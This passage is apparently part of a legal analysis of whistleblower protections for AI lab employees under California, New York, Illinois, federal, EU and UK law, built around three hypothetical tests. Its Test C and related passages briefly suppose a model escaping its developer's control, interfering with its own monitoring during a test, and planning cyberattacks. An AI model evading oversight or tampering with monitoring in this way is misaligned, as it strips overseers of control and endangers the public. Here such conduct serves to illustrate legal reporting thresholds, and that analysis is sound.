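The breach alone would not violate the Act at the smaller company, which has revenue of $400 million. But the Act forbids every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the smaller company kept telling the public that it stored these models on restricted servers, an employee who knew otherwise might still have a violation to report. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

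Test C is much harder. The employee has to be a covered employee and has to connect the result to one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, which include evading the developer's control but not doing AI research. She might argue that the company intends to let the model build its successor, that staff will understand the successor less well, and that it could escape their control and then kill more than 50 people in a single incident. The company's lawyers would dispute every step and would also argue that a danger from a model nobody has built yet is not "specific", a word the Act does not define.

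A high score on the test is therefore probably not enough. Her case would be much stronger if the model had also interfered with its monitoring during the test, or if managers had approved a plan to let it train new models with almost no supervision. She would need to explain how this model, used in this way, could cause a catastrophe, but she would not have to prove that one was coming.

She may do better to look for a violation of the law. Large developers have to send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If the company assessed that risk using Test C and left the assessment out of its summary, or publicly denied that its models had such abilities, it may have broken the law. Any employee could report that under section 1102.5 without estimating how many people could die.

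Her report might also have more effect. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A warning about Test C could therefore be fully protected but not reach anyone with the power to stop the work.

Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised annual reports on disclosures by covered employees. These reports will provide the first official figures on how employees use the law, but they may not show how many people suffered retaliation or went to court.

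### How the Act became narrower

California had considered broader protection before. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have banned retaliation against employees (Broad-Cavanagh, 2024, *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*). It would also have covered contractors, advisers and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that investigated the history of SB 53. Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which described advantages of protecting contractors and third parties.

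Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member. The Public Press found that amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, narrowed coverage to employees whose duties include critical safety incidents. The newspaper could not establish who had asked for the change. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The legislature released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, but it released no direct correspondence with Wiener.

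An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. TechNet and the state's chamber of commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

Some early supporters were disappointed with the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened transparency in a lightly regulated industry. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. That overstates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but an employee without a lawyer may well misread it the same way and stay silent.

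Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. He also argued that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and in not being "dragged in public or in private".

His concern about secrets carries less weight because the Act protects reports only to the government and to people inside the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. Under section 1102.5, every employee can already take confidential evidence of a crime to the government. His concern about unfounded accusations is harder to dismiss, since a warning about danger depends more on judgment than a report of a crime does. But the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes many weak claims, and the legislature could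 have kept it while covering all employees.

Section 1107.1 does not require harm to have happened before it protects an employee who reports a risk. The Public Press made a common mistake when it reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes and violations of law, employees are protected only if someone has already been injured or killed. It confused the list of critical safety incidents, which determines who is a covered employee, with the list of things those employees may report.

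Wiener said SB 53 was the first law he knew of that protects people who warn about safety practices that may be legal. But the newspaper found older examples, including federal laws for aviation and railroads and a California law for health care. New York's general whistleblower statute is another.

### New York

California's Labor Code applies to people whose employment contracts come under California law. A researcher in a lab's New York office would probably have to rely on New York law, even if colleagues in California worked on the same tests.

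The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will not help much, because the final version has no whistleblower section and gives nobody a private right to sue over a violation. An earlier version barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Whistleblowers in New York will depend on the state's existing law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

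That law is broader than SB 53. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law, or that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to Columbia University's notice to staff. It also protects someone who refuses to take part in the conduct. Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022) defines employees to include former employees and individuals working as independent contractors, so an outside tester could qualify.

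Section 740 was much weaker before an amendment took effect in 2022. Courts routinely dismissed claims if the violation did not create a specific danger to public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. A claim now requires either a violation or a danger.

Unlike California's statute, New York's requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body (Case Western Reserve University, *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). Exceptions apply if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or the employee reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy the evidence. Someone who reports Test A directly to the FBI should be ready to explain why an exception applied.

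New York's law would protect reports of all three tests more evenly than SB 53. Test A is a federal crime, and from January 2027 Test B will violate the RAISE Act if the Act covers the model. Someone who reports Test C still has to show a "specific" danger, but does not have to belong to a safety team or predict more than 50 casualties. LawAI notes that the New York law can cover a risk of significant harm to even one person.

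### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a section on whistleblowers, unlike New York's AI law. Most of that section copies California's law, including the definition of a covered employee, the threshold of more than 50 people, and the requirement for an anonymous internal channel. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients of reports. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

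It leaves out California's provisions on legal fees, the burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no private right to sue, so a dismissed employee will have to rely mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* strengthened that Act from January 2025.

The general Act protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer is breaking the law, or that its conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Before 2025, the Act required reasonable cause for that belief. The employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member. The Act also covers many contract workers. It excludes only those who meet all three parts of an independence test, whose requirements include controlling their own work and running an established business.

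Its remedies are more specific than those in SB 53. They include reinstatement, back pay with interest, future lost pay, legal fees, up to $10,000 in additional damages and a $10,000 penalty that the employer pays to the employee. The state attorney general can also investigate and sue. Retaliation includes interfering with a former employee's search for a new job, which is important because the industry has few leading employers. The employer has a defence if it acted solely for other reasons.

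Someone who reported Test C from an Illinois office would have a better chance of legal protection than a colleague in California. She would have to honestly believe that the danger was substantial and specific, but she could work in any department and would not have to predict a particular number of casualties.

SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law. The Act's other disclosure rules cover reports to agencies and managers, but this sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it could protect an employee who tells a journalist. However, a court might decide that the legislature did not intend such broad protection, so relying on the literal wording would be a considerable risk for an employee.

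The new sentence will be of limited use for Test B at first, because Illinois law does not require large developers to comply with a framework until January 1, 2028. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies a year earlier, so an Illinois employee who finds an unrestricted model on the wrong servers during 2027 would benefit from checking what the company has told the public about its security.

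## What does US federal law protect, and what would the proposed Act add?

Federal law protects a researcher who reports a prohibited test only if the test also involves a subject Congress has already legislated on, such as investor fraud, government contracts or nuclear safety. The proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AWPA) would protect reports about AI directly, including warnings about some dangers even when no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

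### If the company misled investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, violations of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud, but it does not list hacking among these offenses. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, employees of publicly traded companies with AI products may be able to use the law if their report involves one of the listed offenses.

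Someone who reports Test A would therefore need more than the attack itself to be protected. Suppose a listed company tells its shareholders that it never tests models on other companies' live systems, but then runs such a test. An employee could reasonably believe that the company had misled investors about a serious legal risk. If the company had told investors nothing about its testing, she would have a much weaker case. A report of Test B would be harder to protect on these grounds, because investors may not care which servers a model was on.

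The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help employees of private companies, since a company that lies to investors in a funding round may be committing securities fraud. But the employee has to report to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect someone who has reported only to a manager.

### If the company works for the government

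The False Claims Act punishes companies that defraud the federal government and protects people who try to stop the fraud. It would apply only if the lab had a federal contract or grant and the test made the lab's claims for payment false. For example, a contract might require the lab to keep unreleased models on restricted servers. If the lab ran Test B and then billed the government as though it had complied, an employee could report possible fraud. Without such a term, Test B probably would not be fraud.

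Another statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. A parallel law covers Defense Department and NASA contractors. Both protect reports of legal violations related to a contract and reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

That second category could cover a warning about Test C. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that private-sector protections generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing, which leaves out AI safety warnings. The contractor laws are an important exception. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so some of their researchers may have had more protection than they realised.

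An employee would need legal advice before relying on this protection. She has to find out whether her employer has a relevant contract, and the company might argue that the danger must relate to that contract, although the law's wording does not require it. She must also report to a permitted recipient, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Special rules apply to intelligence work.

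These laws could cover more tests if Congress gives contractors new duties. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If a contractor then hid a test result that it had to report, an employee might be able to report this as a violation related to the contract.

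### Nuclear safety and criminal retaliation

Nuclear industry workers have had their own whistleblower law since 1978, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The law protects employees of licensed nuclear facilities, their contractors and some Energy Department contractors when they report violations of nuclear safety law.

Testing whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear bomb does not make an AI lab a nuclear employer under the nuclear whistleblower law. The law would be more relevant if a covered Energy Department contractor helped run the test and mishandled nuclear material or information.

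For Test A, there is also a criminal law against retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. An employee who told the FBI about the attack could be covered, whether or not her employer is publicly traded. But only prosecutors can bring a case, and it would not get her job back. The law also covers only truthful information, so it is a poor safeguard for someone who was honestly mistaken.

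### What people could report under the AWPA

The AWPA would protect reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI development, deployment or use, or committed during it;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

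Under the bill, the first two are "AI violations" and the third is an "AI security vulnerability". The reporter only needs to reasonably believe that one of them has occurred.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider the danger category the most important part of the bill. They imagine a routine safety test in which a new model, with a bit of coaxing, plans and carries out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds weak safeguards, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. An employee who told the government might have no legal recourse if the company fired her. SB 53 might not help either, because that much damage falls far short of its threshold for a catastrophic risk. The AWPA has no such threshold.

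The words "substantial and specific danger" already appear in the law that protects federal employees, and courts have not read them as requiring a catastrophe. The *Chambers* case concerned a chief of the US Park Police who had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Bullock and Arnold expect that the AWPA would still not cover highly speculative fears about the distant future.

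The requirement that the company failed to "appropriately respond" is new. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) want Congress to remove it. Their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), argues that the phrase has no settled meaning, that courts would take years to define it, and that companies could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. It also warns that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response.

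That last point is a little overstated, because she needs only a reasonable belief in both, not proof. But the wording creates a serious timing problem. An employee who contacts the government on the day of an alarming result may have no failure to report yet, because her managers have had no time to respond. If she waits until they have clearly failed, her warning may come too late.

The phrase has some merit. Labs run capability tests to find dangers, and without the phrase, staff could take every alarming result to Congress even if the company was handling it well. Still, a confidential report to the government does a careful company little harm, and Congress could deal with the timing problem by also protecting reports of dangers that the company has not yet had time to address.

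### Who could report, and to whom

The AWPA would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any department, a much wider group than SB 53 covers. It would prohibit companies from dismissing, threatening, harassing or blacklisting them, or discriminating against them after they leave.

The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. It would also protect those who tell a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect disclosures to the press or watchdog groups. It also protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who broke into a manager's account to get evidence could lose protection.

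The AWPA does not explicitly protect someone who refuses to take part. An evaluator whose manager orders her to run Test A could report the order, but if she refused without reporting it and the company fired her for refusing, the AWPA might not help. California's general statute protects employees who refuse to break the law. Gitau and colleagues propose adding similar protection to the AWPA and extending the Act to cover people who help a colleague make a report.

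### After a dismissal

A dismissed employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

The AWPA borrows its burden of proof from a whistleblower law for airline workers. As under SB 53, the employee has to show only that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, and the company must then prove that it would have done so anyway. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case under the same rules, the Supreme Court held that an employee does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate.

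The burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit why they dismissed a whistleblower. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. This would help in cases like hers, although a company could avoid the presumption by waiting more than 90 days.

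Employees could easily miss the deadlines in the bill. It has no deadline of its own for the complaint to the Labor Department, but it adopts the airline law's procedures, which allow only 90 days. The bill's longer limits apply to the later lawsuit, which an employee could not file more than six years after the retaliation or more than three years after she learned the relevant facts, and never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues interpret this to mean that the later of the first two deadlines applies. The bill doesn't include that wording, so a company might argue for the earlier one, but the ten-year limit would be pointless if the six-year limit always applied.

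An employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Courts usually subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere from her lost pay, so a researcher who quickly found an equally well-paid job might get little from the doubling. Her largest loss could be shares in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill explicitly cover equity, because courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has not yet fully earned.

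No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into private arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold think this would make broad confidentiality agreements much less threatening. But the bill does not forbid companies from writing such agreements, and an employee who believed hers was valid might never report. Gitau and colleagues propose barring employers from impeding or discouraging reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports of securities violations.

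### Tests A, B and C under federal law

| Test | Existing federal statutes | AWPA |
|---|---|---|
| A: attack on a real company's network without permission | Retaliation for telling law enforcement can be a crime; the employee can sue only if another condition applies, such as a link to a federal contract or fraud on investors | Protected as a report of a federal violation |
| B: unreleased model on servers that the framework rules out | Usually not protected, unless a federal contract or a statement to investors covered the model's security | Probably protected as a report of a security lapse |
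| C: model does the research to build its successor | Possibly protected at a federal contractor | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately |

Test B breaks California law but may not break federal law, in which case it would not count as a federal violation under the AWPA. Gitau and colleagues warn that the bill would leave people who report violations of state AI laws unprotected. An employee who reports Test B could still rely on the security category, because moving the weights to an ordinary cluster could make them easier to steal.

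The gap they describe does exist for other broken promises. Suppose the company's framework promises that outside experts will test every model, and managers skip this step to meet a deadline. Skipping the test makes nothing easier to steal, so an employee who reported it would have to show a specific danger. The proposed amendment would cover violations of state laws related to AI, and reports of them to state regulators. Gitau and colleagues concede that a federal law protecting reports of state violations adds legal complications, but point out that the law for federal employees already covers violations of "any law". An employee in California could already use section 1102.5, so the amendment would mainly give her better remedies.

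For Test C, she would not have to work on safety or predict the number of casualties, but she would need to explain what harm the model might cause and how soon. Her case would be stronger if she had warned her managers and they had gone ahead without new precautions. If they had paused the project to investigate, the company could say it had responded appropriately.

### Staff of outside evaluation organisations

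Outside evaluators can learn things a lab would prefer to keep quiet. Gitau and colleagues mention labs that publish only some results, design tests to understate a model's abilities, or misrepresent findings to regulators. Under the AWPA, an evaluator's protection would depend on who pays her.

The bill covers a virologist whom the lab pays directly as a freelancer. It does much less for a researcher employed by an evaluation organisation, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for her work. The lab may pay the organisation rather than the researcher, and in some partnerships it pays nobody. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the researcher would have no protection against the lab.

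The AWPA would give her some protection against her own employer even if the violation was someone else's, so the evaluation organisation could not legally fire her for telling the FBI about a crime at the lab. But the lab could refuse to work with her again or end the whole organisation's access, and she would have no claim against it under the Act for doing so. An organisation that depends on access to a few labs would have a strong incentive to keep its staff quiet.

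Raising the problem with the lab would be riskier still. The AWPA protects internal reports only if they go to people at the reporter's own employer. If the evaluator told the lab's head of safety, and the evaluator's own organisation then dismissed her to placate the lab, she might have no protection.

Congress and the Supreme Court have both dealt with similar gaps in the financial sector. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to these subsidiaries in 2010.

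In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own staff. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds. Both said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns about possible fraud. The employers argued that the law covered only a public company's own staff. The funds were subject to the rules for public companies but, as is common in that industry, had no employees, so their reading would have left nobody at the funds to protect. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority's reading might let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

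Gitau and colleagues consider the evaluators' problem directly analogous. The analogy is close, but Lawson and Zang sued their own employers, and the Court did not decide whether a contractor's employee could sue the contractor's client. Evaluators also need protection from the client, so Congress would have to go further than *Lawson*.

The proposed amendment would cover anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. It would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract, whether or not it pays them. One option would let the evaluator go directly to federal court.

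The bill's remedies would also need some adjustment, because reinstatement and back pay make little sense for someone the lab never employed. A judge could perhaps restore her access under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy", but it would be clearer if Congress said so.

The Act could lead labs to invite fewer evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may already worry that visiting evaluators will uncover improprieties that create legal risks. They recommend that both sides agree on legal protections before a visit begins. Until the law changes, an evaluation organisation could use that agreement to secure its staff's right to report concerns to the government, but a small organisation may have little bargaining power.

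### Other amendments, and the objections

The AWPA makes a company that retaliates compensate the employee but does not fine it. Gitau and colleagues also propose a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Under their proposal, individual managers could face up to a year in prison for deliberate retaliation, or up to five years in aggravated cases.

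Fines on this scale would deter a large lab far more than California's $10,000 penalty. They might also reduce support for the bill. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold reported finding no substantial pushback from industry. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy writer Dean Ball, both usually wary of AI regulation, had reacted favourably to similar protections in SB 53. Bullock and Arnold suggest this may be because such laws require so little of companies.

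Another proposal would bar employers from using a worker's visa to retaliate. A foreign researcher who loses her job may have only about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, so money from a lawsuit years later would come too late to help her stay. Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to intervene once there is reasonable cause to believe that a company retaliated. This would add less than it seems to, because the airline law's procedures already let the Labor Department order reinstatement at that stage.

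The most contentious amendment may be to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and they consider the AWPA's limits on who can receive disclosures sensible. A narrow exception for emergencies would reduce that risk, but an employee could still misjudge what counts as an emergency and publish a method for making a weapon, which could not be retracted.

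### Where the bills stand

The AWPA has made little progress as a separate bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792* page for the Senate version shows no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no further action on the House version either. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment would become law only if both chambers kept it in the final text. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

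A broader House proposal initially included whistleblower protections but later lost them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors the AWPA in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined protections for employees with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Because the draft covered so many subjects, their opposition is weak evidence of their views on whistleblowers.

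In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill based on the draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes nine sections, none of which deals with whistleblowers.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, would still change what employees could report. It would require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which would make Test B a federal violation. It defines a large developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A company with annual revenue of $400 million, too small for SB 53's framework rules, could therefore qualify. The AWPA would protect an employee who reported such a violation, but the FRONTIER Act alone would not.

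A report about Test C could also have more effect under the bill, because the secretary of commerce would be able to suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, which would have 72 hours to refer such a risk to the secretary. But the bill would give no whistleblower protection to a verifier's employee whose managers suppressed the finding.

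### Could federal law override state protections?

The AWPA has no clause overriding state law, but section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause was aimed at. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that laws already in force would survive.

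The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so it should not preempt general whistleblower statutes such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740. SB 53's whistleblower section is at greater risk of preemption because it applies only to frontier developers. The bill does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it bars states from regulating, but a company might argue that SB 53's internal reporting channel is a form of incident reporting.

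Employees could lose protection even if every whistleblower statute stayed in force. If the FRONTIER Act overrode SB 53's duty to comply with a framework, Test B would no longer violate state law. A Californian could instead report the federal violation under section 1102.5, which also covers federal law. But the federal duty would begin a year after the bill became law, so if the state duty ended sooner, Test B might violate neither duty until the federal one began.

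Trahan has since moved towards protecting stronger state laws. On November 19, 2026, she called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones. Democrats will control the House from January, and the bill's sponsors are already rewriting it in this direction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

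The Trump administration is trying to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some federal broadband funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not repeal SB 53, so an employee can still rely on that law unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

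## What protection do researchers in the EU and the UK have?

EU and UK laws protect whistleblowers in every industry, including some who go to the press. A researcher in an American lab's Dublin or London office can rely on these laws, but a colleague in California mostly cannot, even if the lab has signed the EU's code of practice, which tells companies not to retaliate.

### Who can report under the EU Directive

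The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. A dismissed researcher therefore sues under national law, such as Irish, French or German law, and some of these laws give more protection than others. In their online guide to how the Directive relates to the AI Act, Koivula and Koch found that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. The European Commission found shortcomings in several of these laws in a 2024 review.

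The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Companies also may not retaliate against the reporter's colleagues or relatives, or against anyone who helped with the report.

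An outside evaluator gets much more protection from these rules than from the AWPA. She can report a breach at a lab she deals with through her work, even if the lab doesn't pay her. The Directive also protects the organisation she works for, and it counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation. A lab that never invited the organisation back would be harder to challenge.

The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, public health, data protection or network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it complies with the rule's wording. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it, but she keeps her protection if she turns out to be wrong about either. The Directive has no separate category for dangers that break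 no rule.

### From the first report to going public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to tell the person who made it what they are doing about it. Member states must encourage people to use this channel first if the company can deal with the problem and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation, but a researcher can go straight to a national authority. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases. She has the same protection if she reports to an EU body such as the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act. The office takes reports online through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

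A researcher may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action by the deadline. An internal report alone is not enough, although Koivula and Koch's guide suggests that it is. She may go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. She may also do so if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company.

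Whoever receives a researcher's report must keep her identity confidential, along with any details that could reveal it. They need her explicit consent to tell anyone outside the staff authorised to handle reports. The main exception is for investigations and court cases in which the law requires disclosure, and even then they must usually warn her first and explain why.

The burden of proof favours a researcher more in the EU than in California, where she would have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. Under the Directive, she has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its actions. She is entitled to full compensation, and no employment contract can waive her rights.

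The Directive does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their rules on classified information, and it covers reports about defence procurement only where EU procurement laws apply. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A researcher who tests a model for a defence ministry may therefore get no help from either law.

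### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act infringements and to the people who make them. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission acknowledged that such reports were not automatically protected before Article 87 took effect. They could still qualify under another area the Directive covers, such as product safety.

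Article 87 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, as planned. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Article 87 or the Act's general start date. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

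The July regulation also gave staff a new kind of violation to report. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned the sale of AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent safety testing where national law permits it, so an employee who objects to such a test still has to check whether her own country's criminal law allows it.

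National law may be slow to reflect Article 87. When the EU passed its laws on digital markets and crypto-assets, it added them to the list of statutes in the Directive's annex, but it did not add the AI Act. A national whistleblower law that copies the annex may therefore not mention AI. An employee cannot normally enforce a directive against a private employer. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so she could argue that Article 87 protects her even if national law does not, but a court would have to agree. Koivula and Koch expect delays in some countries, and noted in 2025 that Ireland had not yet named a specialist authority for AI reports.

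### What the code of practice offers a Californian

Measure 8.3 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how a company should encourage its staff to take risk seriously. This includes informing workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from the company's models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information.

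Kodama and Chen describe both as commitments, but the wording is softer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes the yearly notice as one of several "examples of a healthy risk culture". A company could argue that it is free to show such a culture in other ways, though it would have difficulty reconciling that culture with firing a whistleblower.

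The non-retaliation item is broader than the Directive in two ways. It covers information about risks even if no one has broken a rule, and it has no geographical limit. As written, it covers a researcher in San Francisco who tells the authorities about Test C.

A researcher with a Californian contract and a Californian employer could not easily enforce this protection. The Directive would not cover her, because it applies only when EU law governs the working relationship. The code of practice gives her no right to sue either, and the July regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". If her employer fired her, the Commission might treat that as a sign that the company was ignoring the code and examine its compliance with the AI Act more closely, but it could not reinstate her.

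California law might help her more. If the company had repeated the promise in its frontier AI framework, breaking it would violate SB 53. The company could then be fined up to a hundred times the state's ordinary penalty for retaliation, though she would not receive the money. A written policy against retaliation can also support a claim that the company had agreed not to dismiss her for reporting, but such a claim is hard to win if her contract says the job is at-will, as many do.

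A Californian can also report to the AI Office, but she may have no protection from retaliation. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), confirms that people outside the EU can use the channel but do not gain EU protection by doing so. California's statutes may not protect her either. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules, not European ones, and the AI Office is not among the recipients listed in section 1107.1. AIWI suggests that she may qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure. She would be safer if she also reported any breach of American law to California's attorney general.

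### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and has kept its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. A report is a "qualifying disclosure" if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, and an attempt to conceal any of these.

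The Act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors. It leaves out volunteers, people who are genuinely self-employed and most job applicants, all of whom the Directive can cover.

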